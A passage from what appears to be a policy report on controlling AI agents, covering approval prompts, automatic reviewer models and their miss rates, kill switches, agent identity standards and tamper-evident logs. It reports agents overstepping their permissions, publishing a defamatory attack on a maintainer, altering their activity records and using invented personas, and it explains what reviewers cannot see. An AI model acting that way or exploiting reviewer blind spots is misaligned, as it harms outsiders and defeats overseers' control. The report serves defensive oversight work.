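Mitchell, Ghosh and two co-authors had earlier argued for a firmer limit in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). The paper describes five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and when to continue. At the highest, it writes and runs new code. The paper defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can do this "beyond predefined constraints".

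They argue that risks to people grow as users give up control, and that an agent free to write any code could override the limits people set for it. They sorted published claims about agents under 14 values, such as privacy, safety and efficiency. They found that both benefits and risks grew with autonomy, but found no clear benefit from the final step to full autonomy. They prefer semi-autonomous systems that have firm boundaries and that people can reliably override. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way and people found the mistake by comparing separate warning systems.

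The opposing view is that compulsory approval mostly gets in the way. In its February study of agent use, Anthropic warned that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits" (quoted in jc-aiwiki). Gomes and McPeak make a similar case about the coding tool Cursor in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, saying that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts. Both companies sell agents that are more attractive when they interrupt less, but the experiments on approval largely support them on this point.

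The case against full autonomy is convincing about keeping the power to stop an agent, but less convincing about how much autonomy to allow. Ordinary coding agents write and run new code all day, so whether they are fully autonomous depends on what counts as a predefined constraint. If a sealed-off test environment counts, most of these agents are not fully autonomous and the proposal would not affect them, but if it doesn't, the proposal would rule out tools that many programmers use. Serious harm to third parties can also happen well below the top level of autonomy, since an agent with permission to publish can defame someone without writing any new code. The people who caught the false alarm had independent evidence to compare, which an approval prompt rarely provides.

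The objection about friction is much stronger against approving every action than against a few well-chosen checkpoints. Hossain and colleagues' participants took about twice as long with the two fuller prompts as with the shortest one, but they approved about half as many harmful requests, so the added friction improved safety somewhat.

Approval prompts can protect outsiders even when nobody reads them, because each click takes time. At two seconds a click, one person would have needed about 73 hours to approve the 131,000 comments that four accounts posted on Moltbook. A limit on posting would achieve the same thing with less tedium.

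The two positions can be reconciled, since developers can ensure that someone can stop an agent without making people approve every command. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* supports this approach by treating autonomy as a design choice, so a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user.

### Operators who don't care

Nearly all of these remedies require the operator to spend time or money, and on public platforms much of the benefit goes to strangers. A company with a reputation to protect may adopt some of them anyway. The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh was anonymous and wanted fewer messages from it, so they would have had no reason to set up a daily review, let alone find an independent reviewer.

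Developers could turn on the most important checkpoints by default, such as the one for posts about named people. Many people never change a default, so this would help with operators who are careless but not determined to bypass the checkpoints. But if operators can switch a checkpoint off, as many Claude Code users already do with permission checks, they can do so without asking the people it protects.

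## Limits, automatic reviewers and emergency stops

Some controls keep working when the operator isn't paying attention. Software can enforce limits set in advance on an agent, and a second model can check each action before it happens. If both fail, someone can still stop the agent and undo part of what it did.

### Limits set in advance

*Least privilege* is an old rule in computer security that each user or program should have only the access its task requires. For the bug-fixing agent, that might mean an account that can propose changes but not accept them, no access to passwords or private files, and a fixed budget. Security specialists have begun to speak of "least agency", which suggests limiting what an agent may do on its own as well as what it can open. SC Media reported that Ben Hanson of the company Zenity endorsed the term at the Black Hat conference in August 2026.

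Coding agents often work in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that restricts access to the rest of the computer and to the internet. By default, OpenAI's coding agent Codex can read files, edit those in one designated area and run local commands, but it can't use the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.

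A limit enforced by software is also more dependable than an instruction. If a user tells Claude Code not to publish any code, its automatic reviewer blocks attempts to do so, but the instruction can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a "deny rule", which the software enforces separately. Deny rules apply even in the mode that skips permission checks, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

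Limits are hardest to set for an agent whose job is to deal with outsiders. Cutting off internet access would have prevented both the attack on Shambaugh and the UK AISI incident, but the agent that attacked Shambaugh was meant to contribute to public projects, and AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. Sandboxes also take work to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability. People who tire of this tend to loosen the limits.

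### What a cap can bound

An agent that has to post in public can still have a cap on how much it posts. If it can make at most c posts an hour, and each takes up at most h minutes of other people's time, then

harm in one hour ≤ c × h

If the agent can open at most two pull requests an hour and each takes ten minutes to read, it can use up at most 20 minutes of maintainers' time per hour, however badly it malfunctions.

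This bound applies to a single account, and with N accounts it becomes N × c × h. Owners of agents on Moltbook had an average of 88 each. Under the same cap, 88 agents could send 176 pull requests an hour, which would take more than 29 hours to read.

The cap would still make flooding harder. At two comments an hour, the four accounts that flooded Moltbook could have posted only 192 comments in a day, and matching their 131,000 in that time would have taken more than 2,700 accounts. How hard that would be depends on how easily people can open accounts, which is up to the platform.

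An operator can avoid the problem among its own agents by counting all their posts in one place. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, recommends controls that cover a whole fleet of agents and "fail closed". For a posting cap, failing closed would mean that agents can't post if the software can't read the count.

A cap on posts does much less to prevent harm that takes only one post. If a defamatory post takes up 100 hours of its victim's time, as in the earlier example, a cap of two posts an hour still allows 200 hours of harm every hour. Spending caps are more useful here because they limit the size of the loss as well as the number of mistakes. An agent with $50 on a prepaid card can't spend $5,000, though this mainly protects the operator.

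Delaying publication gives people time to catch a bad post. Suppose that someone notices a fault T hours after it begins and needs another S hours to stop the agent, and that every post waits in a queue for D hours. The number of bad posts that get out is then at most

c × (T + S − D)

or zero if D is longer than T + S. With two posts an hour, eight hours to notice the fault and one hour to stop the agent, 18 bad posts appear if there is no delay and none if the delay is 12 hours.

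A delay can also make the fault take longer to notice, since readers can't complain about a post they haven't seen. A person or software therefore has to check posts while they are in the queue. The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh hadn't read the attack before it appeared, so a delay alone might only have postponed it.

### How automatic reviewers decide

Claude Code's auto mode, now the default for new terminal sessions, first checks each action against any rules the user or their company has written. It then allows most read-only actions and most edits to files inside the project. It sends the rest, including most shell commands, to the reviewer model.

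The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier actions, because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. So if the user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel a job with a particular number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

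Anthropic tested other arrangements before choosing this one. The reviewer caught fewer actions that overstepped when it also saw the explanations and results. It caught the most when it saw only the actions, but then it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

The reviewer checks the action against a list of things to block, then a list of exceptions, and then what the user authorised. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised, so a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't permit deleting a whole batch of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the reviewer identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permitting more than it did.

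When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. An unattended run may have no user to ask. In March, Anthropic said such a run would end at this point, but according to its newer documentation, the action stays blocked and the agent keeps working. Ending the run seems safer for an agent on a public platform, because repeated blocks suggest a problem and nobody is there to investigate it.

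The reviewer in Cursor's Auto-review is a small model that can open files in the project before allowing or blocking an action, because a command to run a script doesn't show what the script does. It is more lenient when less is at stake. When it blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent can often take a narrower action instead.

According to Gomes and McPeak, the reviewer blocks about 4 percent of the actions it checks, and about 7 percent of chats include at least one interruption. These figures measure how often the reviewer interrupts, but Gomes and McPeak don't report how many harmful actions it misses. They describe testing whether it gives the same answer when it is given the same case repeatedly. If it allowed an action six times and blocked it four, they usually found that the written policy was too vague.

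OpenAI's reviewer for Codex checks actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, mostly requests to leave the sandbox. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, it reviewed 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The software interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. If the reviewer gets too many harmless requests, OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users to adjust the sandbox before teaching the reviewer to approve them.

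### What the results show

The closest thing to evidence from ordinary use is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions. Serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval (6.3 percent) than in auto mode (2.4 percent). Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale, where deleting rows from a production database scores 7. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

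The percentages describe only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs overall. Anthropic doesn't say what share of sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose, as an invented example, that they flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto-mode sessions. Flagged sessions with serious harm would then make up 0.063 percent of all manual sessions and 0.072 percent of all auto-mode sessions, and auto mode would look slightly worse. But auto mode lets Claude work for longer without interruption, so the same rate of harm per session could mean less harm per action.

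Auto mode also improved after outside testing. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent.

The 7 percent figure includes attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic, but the reviewer also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. If its miss rate on these attacks also started at 12 percent, it would have fallen to just under 8 percent. Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks.

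Apollo designed the attacks to expose weaknesses, so the 7 percent figure doesn't measure the share of harmful actions the reviewer misses in normal work. The 17 percent miss rate from March came from a small set of real cases, and the reviewer has since changed. Real cases may also be harder to recognise than deliberate attacks, because an agent that oversteps can appear to be solving the user's problem.

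A good result in auto mode isn't always due to the reviewer. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions could hijack an agent. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without permission checks, so the reviewer could improve the result very little. Codex's reviewer made a larger difference in the same test. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19 percent of the time when the model had full access and 5.8 percent of the time with the reviewer.

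Independent results are less favourable to reviewers that judge an action by its text. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 682 tasks in which the obvious approach could cause harm. Harm occurred in 19.7 percent of tasks with no reviewer, and in 14.8 to 18.8 percent with a reviewer of this kind, depending on which of five was used. Auto mode had the lowest rate, but the researchers ran it with an OpenAI model as the reviewer and a Chinese model as the agent, so the result is better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product Anthropic sells.

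The researchers' own system, Caper, reduced the figure to 6.7 percent. It runs each command in an isolated workspace, shows the reviewer what changed, and then keeps the changes or restores the earlier state. In a second set of tests, Caper blocked 1 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 61.8 percent when the same reviewer couldn't see what the command had done. The median decision took 3.2 seconds. These results suggest that what a reviewer can see matters more than how strict it is, but other groups have yet to repeat them.

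A trial run is less useful for public posts, because it shows the reviewer the text of a message but not how the maintainer who receives it will react.

### Whose environment the reviewer protects

Anthropic gives three examples of actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 computing units and had queued deletions that would have destroyed running training jobs. In the third, someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full administrative control. All three actions threatened Anthropic's own data, computers or accounts.

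The default list of blocked actions has a similar emphasis, mostly covering leaking secrets, deleting data, changing live systems and weakening security. Some rules also help outsiders, such as one that blocks a pull request to another organisation's project unless the user named that project. Under such a rule, the agent that attacked Shambaugh might have had to ask before approaching matplotlib, since its operator had told it to look for bugs in scientific software generally.

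But the default list doesn't cover false accusations. Anthropic and OpenAI let companies add their own rules, so a company could set the reviewer to block every post that criticises a named person. It would be much harder to have it judge which accusations are true, because the reviewer in auto mode isn't given the web pages the agent read or the agent's reasons for believing them. It also checks actions against what the user authorised, so it protects outsiders least when the user wants to harm them.

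### Stopping an agent and undoing its actions

Stopping an agent can mean several things. *Pausing* it prevents new actions but preserves its work, so that someone can inspect it and perhaps let it continue. *Revoking its credentials* cancels the passwords or access keys it uses for its accounts. *Rollback* restores files or a database to an earlier saved state. Hemingway (2026), in *Should organisations build their own AI kill switches?*, advises organisations to keep such controls outside the agent's reasoning, so that stopping it doesn't depend on its cooperation.

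Pausing an agent is less disruptive than shutting it down, because a shutdown can leave a customer charged for an order that the agent never placed. But an agent that runs on a schedule may start again unless someone also cancels the schedule. Revoking an agent's credentials is often the most useful measure on a public platform, because it can work even when nobody knows where the agent is running.

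In a 2026 poll by ISACA, an association for technology auditors and security staff, 56 percent of respondents didn't know how long it would take them to halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32 percent thought they could do it within an hour, and 7 percent thought it would take longer. At the pace of the Moltbook flood, an agent operation could post more than 5,000 comments in an hour.

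Rollback works only on systems that someone can restore. If an agent sends a password to a stranger, restoring the agent's files doesn't delete the stranger's copy. Wu and colleagues also tested a system that shows the coding agent what it has changed and lets it undo the changes. Harm occurred in 21.2 percent of the 682 tasks, slightly more than with no approval system, but the difference is about ten tasks and could be due to chance.

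The owner of the password can at least replace it, which makes the stolen copy useless. Payments are harder to undo. Restoring the operator's accounting records doesn't bring the money back, because it is now in someone else's account. A bank may be able to reverse the payment, but if the recipient has already withdrawn the money, the operator may have to go to court or accept the loss.

A published accusation may be impossible to undo completely. The author can delete it, but people will have read it and may have copied it, and a correction won't reach all of them. The agent that attacked Shambaugh didn't delete its post.

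### Who can stop an agent on a private machine

Several people and organisations can interfere with an agent running on someone's own computer, but most control only one thing the agent needs.

| Who | What they can stop | What limits their control |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | The agent, its schedule and its credentials | They may be asleep, careless or hostile |
| The company hosting the model | The agent's access to that model | The operator may use another provider or a model on their own computer |
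| The company renting out the server | The machine the agent runs on | The operator may own the machine |
| The platform | The agent's account there | The agent may have accounts elsewhere |
| The person harmed | Nothing directly | They have to persuade one of the others to act |

Security products help mainly when a company manages the machines. In November 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) announced a kill switch that controls access to AI models through its Falcon security platform. Such a switch wouldn't have helped Shambaugh, because the agent ran on a stranger's machine. It also used models from several providers, so cutting off one of them might not have stopped it. Only its anonymous operator could easily have shut it down.

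The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill introduced in July 2026, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems, cut off users and suspend particular accounts. The government could order them to act after certain incidents, such as unintended behaviour by an AI system that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. Congressman Lieu, one of the bill's two sponsors, argues that officials need options between doing nothing and a complete shutdown. The bill accordingly suggests intermediate steps, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities or returning to an earlier version.

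The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology and offer it to others, so a hobbyist running an agent at home would have no duties under it. It could still affect the hobbyist's agent indirectly, because a covered company would have to be able to suspend accounts it had identified as likely to break the law or its terms of service. Suspending an account wouldn't stop an agent that used a model stored on the hobbyist's own computer. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the US standards institute write guidance on controlling agents.

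### Software that checks software

A model that reviews another model may make the same mistakes. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that the system that writes code at OpenAI and the one that reviews it are part of the same Codex model. If two reviewers each miss 11 percent of harmful actions, only about 1.2 percent get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 11 percent still get through when they always miss the same actions.

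*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had an agent run a vending machine and later added a second agent as its "CEO". The business then did much better at Anthropic's offices, but Anthropic had also improved the models and tools, so it is unclear how much the second agent helped. At the Wall Street Journal's offices, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish, which shows that a second agent can fail to prevent obvious mistakes.

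Adding a person doesn't guarantee an independent check, because people can miss the same problems as models. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic reviewer allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's.

Giving the reviewer different evidence may do more to reduce shared mistakes. A reviewer that sees which files a command changed can disagree with the agent even if both use similar models. Fixed limits avoid the problem, because a cap of two posts an hour doesn't depend on either model's judgment. They also help when a model deliberately hides what it is trying to do, which OpenAI warns its reviewer isn't designed to handle.

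Accountability is harder to fix. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many hands" problem, in which so many organisations help build and run an agent that responsibility for its failures becomes fragmented. An automatic reviewer can make this worse. The developer writes the default rules, the operator's company adds exceptions, an employee gives the agent a goal, and a model applies these instructions to an action that no person saw.

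Supporters of automatic review reply that people are still responsible for the system. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, argues that people should audit the rules and guardrails instead of individual transactions. People would also check samples of the automatic reviewer's decisions and handle the cases it couldn't resolve.

The workload could be manageable. At the rates in OpenAI's snapshot, the company with 1,000 agents from the earlier example would have 14 refusals an hour, 6 of which would reach a person. One employee could spend ten minutes on each. The real number would probably be higher, because the snapshot included many routine actions and the example counts only consequential ones.

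Setting rules is also a better basis for accountability than approving hundreds of commands. A manager who decides whether agents may publish without review has time to think and ask for advice, so it is fairer to hold that manager responsible than an employee who clicked "allow" on the eightieth prompt of the day.

The weak point is that mistakes the automatic reviewer misses never reach the person who handles exceptions. Auditors have to look for them among the actions the reviewer allowed, and random samples will usually miss the rare ones.

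The reply is most convincing for a company that can name the people who wrote the rules and check the records. An operator like the one in the matplotlib case is unlikely to audit anything. Even in a well-run company, the people who set the rules work for the operator or the developer. A maintainer who receives the agent's code has no say in what the reviewer blocks, and may not be able to find out who runs the agent.

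## Identifying agents and keeping records of what they do

To oversee an agent, anyone other than its operator needs to know that the account belongs to an agent and who is responsible for it. Otherwise a platform can't apply rules meant for agents, or hold all of one operator's accounts to a single posting limit. People harmed by an agent also need someone to complain to, but in the matplotlib case nobody could trace the operator.

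An *agent identifier* is a verifiable credential that marks an account or request as coming from an agent and links it to a responsible operator. The idea owes most to Alan Chan and his co-authors. Their paper *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) compares agent identifiers to aircraft identifiers, which pick out a particular plane and let people look up facts about its type. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues that agents will need shared systems of this kind, much as the internet needs secure connections.

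### From registration to revocation

Suppose the agent that fixes bugs had an identifier. Its operator would sign up with an issuer, which might check a company's registration or a person's bank card. The agent's software would then create two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that the issuer publishes. The software would use the private key to sign each request. Anyone with the public key could check the signature, but only the holder of the private key could make one.

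When the agent opens a pull request, the code host checks the signature and stores the identifier with the request. If the agent later attacks the maintainer, she can report the identifier. The code host can suspend every account linked to that identifier, and the issuer can revoke it so that other platforms stop accepting it. The maintainer doesn't need to know the operator's name for either step, but if she wants to sue, a court could order the issuer to disclose it.

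Current proposals each cover only part of this process.

### Signing requests

The signature is the part that has advanced furthest. Most agents that identify themselves today use either a name in their requests, which any software can copy, or a published list of network addresses, which is expensive to set up. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on a signature-based replacement called Web Bot Auth.

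*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how an agent could sign its requests to a website. A signed request carries three extra lines. One gives a web address where the agent's public keys are available, another lists what the signature covers and when it expires, and the third contains the signature. The site fetches the keys from that address, keeps a copy and checks the signature. The address identifies the agent, so sites will still recognise the agent if it replaces its keys.

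A valid signature proves only that someone holding a key published at that address signed the request. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh improvised a similar manual test, asking anyone who claimed to run the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Passing the test would have shown that the person controlled the account, but not what they had told the agent to do.

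The minimum signature is rather weak for agents that post in public. It has to cover the name of the site but not the page or the text the agent sends. Anyone who obtained a signed request could reuse the signature for a different action on the same site until it expired, and Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. An agent can also sign a digest, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated requests only read pages. A platform that accepts posts from agents should probably require it, since otherwise the signature is poor evidence of what the agent wrote.

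Stolen keys are another weakness, because the protocol has no way to revoke one. The owner can remove the key from the published list, but each site keeps accepting it until the site refreshes its copy of the list. In one example in the draft, sites may keep their copy for a day. At two posts an hour, a thief could publish 48 posts on each site in that day, on top of any published before the owner noticed the theft. A site could block the address sooner, but the protocol gives the owner no way to alert the site.

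The working group's charter, IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, excludes identifying the person behind an agent, tracking agents' reputations and detecting bots that don't take part. It also excludes interfaces built for software instead of people, which agents often use to submit code. Code hosts already require an access token for these interfaces, but a token shows which account is acting, not whether an agent is using it.

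The standard is late. The group planned to submit its technical specifications for approval in April 2026, but Meunier and Major's September version was still a working draft. Minutes from the IETF (2025) show that several participants objected in November 2025 and asked the group to define the problem first. Companies haven't waited for the final version. Akamai, which handles web traffic for other companies' sites, offers to check signatures for its customers and lets them decide whether to allow, delay or block each verified bot.

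### Stating what an agent may do

A platform may also want to know whether the operator permitted a particular action. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Tobin South and colleagues, including Chan, proposes showing this by extending the standards that let people log in to one service with an account from another. One token identifies the user, a second identifies the agent, and a third, the delegation token, records what the user allows the agent to do.

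For the bug-fixing agent, the delegation token might allow pull requests to two named projects until Friday and nothing else. If the model misread its instructions and opened a pull request to a third project, the code host could refuse it. The operator could also cancel the agent's authority without changing their own password.

Delegation tokens work best for permissions that software can check, such as a project's name or a spending limit. They can't settle whether a blog post is fair to the person it names. They also record only the operator's permission, not the maintainer's.

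Web Bot Auth leaves delegation to other standards. Meunier and Major give the example of a user's agent that fetches a page through a remote browser run by another company. The agent and the browser can both sign the request, which shows that the browser passed on something the agent had signed, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. *HTTP Signature-Key Header* (Hardt and Meunier, 2026), a related IETF draft, includes delegation tokens as one of four ways to distribute the keys that sites need.

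The US standards institute, NIST, is working on a related problem. In February 2026, it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper is about how organisations should identify and control agents that can access enterprise systems, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. It drew more than 600 formal responses, and NIST was still presenting its next steps in November, according to the programme for Galluzzo's talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). This work could help a company establish which of its own agents did what, but it would help a maintainer only if the company was willing to share that information.

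### Who keeps the list

A platform that has verified a signature still has to find out who or what the associated address represents. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), an IETF proposal from May, would let an agent's owner publish a "card" listing the agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate, and keys. The card makes the agent easier to look up, but the owner writes it, and signing it doesn't make its statements true.

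A registry can add its own checks. Cloudflare, which sits between many websites and their visitors, already runs a private registry. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains that operators apply through a form and that the company then recognises listed agents by their signatures. Cloudflare's larger customers would be able to set one rule for all signed agents instead of judging each separately.

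Letting a few companies keep the lists of approved agents is convenient, but it gives them a lot of influence over which agents can use the web. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, found that Cloudflare and Akamai served 49 percent of the sites tested and accounted for 75 percent of the refusals that AI agents met. If such a company declines to list a hobbyist's agent, the hobbyist may have nowhere to appeal. Having several competing issuers would reduce this danger, but platforms would then have to decide which issuers check operators properly.

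### What agents gain by identifying themselves

Few agents identify themselves well. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Seven agents published a stable name and network addresses that sites could check, while six used browser-like names and ordinary users' addresses, which make them look like human visitors. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. More agents may sign their requests now, and an agent may do things its documentation doesn't mention.

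The numbers are low partly because sites can refuse access to agents that identify themselves truthfully. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues visited 4,705 popular sites with software that was identical except for the name it gave. They counted a site as refusing a name if it withheld a page from software using that name but served the page to software identifying itself as Chrome.

| Name the software gave | Sites that refused it |
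|---|---|
| Firefox, a browser | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude-User, Anthropic's agent for fetching pages | 17.7% |
| ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's equivalent | 21.2% |
| Googlebot, Google's search crawler | 21.6% |
| GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI | 26.2% |

Sites have commercial reasons to turn AI companies away. According to Cloudflare's figures from mid-2025, reported in *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), Google's crawler read about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, while OpenAI's read 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. But the researchers used all the names in the table falsely, and many sites seem to have been refusing them as impostors. When Chen and colleagues had Anthropic's real fetcher request 180 pages that sites had refused to their imitation of it, it received 77 percent of them. Sites blocked only 2 percent, and the fetcher itself declined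 most of the rest.

This supports the case for signatures, since a large company can already prove its identity through its network addresses and a small operator usually can't. Without proof, an honest agent is refused more often than one that lies about its name. When software on the researchers' university network called itself Chrome instead of using an AI name, about 61 percent of the refusals disappeared. However, the experiment tested reading pages, and the successful fetcher belonged to a well-known company. Sites might be less willing to accept an unknown operator's agent that could prove its identity and wanted to post.

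### What a record should contain

An identifier leads an investigator to an operator, but it takes a record to establish what the agent did and whether anyone could have prevented it. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents gave their users a detailed trace of actions and reasoning. Six showed only summarised reasoning without detailed traces of tool use. For disputes with outsiders, a useful record would contain at least the following:

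| Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The operator's instructions, including earlier versions | Whether the operator ordered the action or could have foreseen it |
| The model and software versions | Whether other agents may have the same fault |
| Web pages and messages the agent had read | Whether hidden instructions hijacked it |
| Each action, with its time, target and exact content | What happened, and to whom |
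| Approvals, including what the prompt showed and how long the person took | Whether anyone really checked |
| The identifier and permissions in force | Who answers for the agent, and whether it exceeded its authority |

Earlier versions of the instructions matter because an agent may be able to rewrite them. Shambaugh wanted the history of the agent's personality file because the final version couldn't show whether a person or the agent had written the combative lines.

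The agent must not be able to change the record either, as one did with its public activity in the UK AISI incident. A common protection is to link the entries in a chain:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here H is a function that turns any text into a short code, and each code depends on the one before it. If someone alters the tenth entry, its code and all the later ones no longer match. An operator could still alter an entry and recompute the codes from there on, so someone else has to hold a recent code for comparison. The platform could store one with every post. If that code still matches, nobody has changed the entries it covers since it was stored, though they may not have been complete or true to begin with.

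Records should treat an agent's explanation of its own behaviour only as text the model wrote. The agent that attacked Shambaugh later commented that "MJ" had deployed it and told it to stop arguing with maintainers. But MJ was the agent's own name, so it seemed to name itself as its operator. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and advised against relying on it much. A more coherent explanation can also be wrong, as when Mythos 5 reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. Investigators should rely on what the surrounding software recorded, such as which pages the agent opened and which messages it sent.

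No single organisation is well placed to hold all the records. The operator has the fullest record but also the most reason to lose it. The company hosting the model sees only the requests that reach that model, and the platform sees only what happens on its own service. A sensible division is for the operator to keep the full log and hand over the relevant entries in a dispute, while the platform keeps the identifier, the public actions and the latest code from the chain. A post that the platform has but the operator's log lacks would then show that the log is incomplete.

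Logs also create privacy risks. They can contain the operator's email and passwords, as well as whatever the agent collected about other people. If an agent researched someone in order to attack them, a complete log would include everything it found about the victim. Operators should therefore remove passwords from logs, restrict access to them, and delete entries after a fixed period unless someone has reported harm.

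### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Platforms could instead ask people to prove that they are people. In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and many co-authors proposed *personhood credentials*, which let someone show a website that they are a person without revealing which one. An issuer, perhaps a government office, checks that the applicant is a person who doesn't already have a credential from it. The person's device then shows the website that it holds a valid credential by using a *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

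To stop one person from opening a thousand accounts, the device also computes a pseudonym from the credential's secret and the site's name. A person always gets the same pseudonym on a given site, so the site can refuse a second account. Their pseudonyms on other sites are different, and the sites can't link them. If a site accepts credentials from k issuers, one person can open at most k accounts with their own credentials.

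Personhood credentials would make it harder for an agent to pressure a maintainer through several invented people, as one did in the UK AISI incident. But a credential doesn't show that a person is typing, because its owner can pass it to an agent, lend it or sell it. The credentials therefore do more to limit how many accounts someone can run than to limit automation.

Credentials also burden everyone in order to control the agents of a few. People without identity documents may not be able to get a credential, and a government that issues them could refuse its critics. Even if the mathematics hides who visits which site, the issuer knows who applied. Sites might start to demand a credential for things people can now do without one, and someone banned under their credential may have no way to start again. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* suggests an alternative to a central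 issuer, in which sites that already know a person, for instance from their purchases, vouch for them by issuing tokens. People with little history online would presumably find these tokens harder to get.

### Anonymous agents

Identifying agents could also expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. A dissident might use an agent to translate and publish reports, and a whistleblower might use one to disguise their writing style. Meunier and Major advise against tying a signing key to an individual and prefer keys that represent a role, a company or a particular bot. The public would then see a pseudonym, and only the issuer would know who the operator is. This would hide the operator's identity from readers and platforms, but a court order or a breach of the issuer's records could still reveal it.

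*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) is an early proposal in which an organisation called an anchor checks that a bot's operator meets its conditions and then vouches for the bot. The bot proves to a site that the anchor has vouched for it, without revealing which bot it is. The site then gives it a credential that works a limited number of times. The site can cap each bot's requests, but it can't recognise a bot that has visited before.

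The drawback of this anonymity is that the site can't ban a particular bot or audit what it has done. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that controls that depend on knowing the abuser are incompatible with anonymity. A bot could also collect many credentials if they were cheap. They mention a $100 payment as one condition for getting a credential. Matching the Moltbook flood in a day, at two comments an hour per account, would take 2,700 or more accounts and cost over $270,000 at that price. But the fee would hardly deter someone who wanted to publish a single defamatory post, and it could put off an honest volunteer.

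How anonymous an agent should be depends on what it does. Anonymous credentials seem well suited to agents that read pages, where the main harm is too much traffic. An agent that posts accusations or submits code can do serious harm with one action, so the case is stronger for giving it a pseudonym that an independent body can trace. That body should need a good reason to trace a pseudonym, because otherwise dissidents would lose the protection of anonymity too.

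### Evasion and bad conduct

Operators who want to cause harm can choose not to register. A missing signature doesn't show that a request came from an agent, because most ordinary requests are unsigned too. Researchers are trying to recognise undeclared agents from the technical traces their software leaves, in work such as *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) and *FP-Agent* (2026). This fingerprinting might show which product is visiting a site, but not who is responsible, because thousands of people may use the same product.

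Web Bot Auth also doesn't prevent a registered operator from abandoning an address that sites have blocked and setting up another. Issuers can make this harder by checking legal identities, provided platforms refuse identifiers from issuers that don't. A thief can avoid the check by using someone else's identifier, and any investigation then leads first to the victim, although records of where the requests came from might clear the victim.

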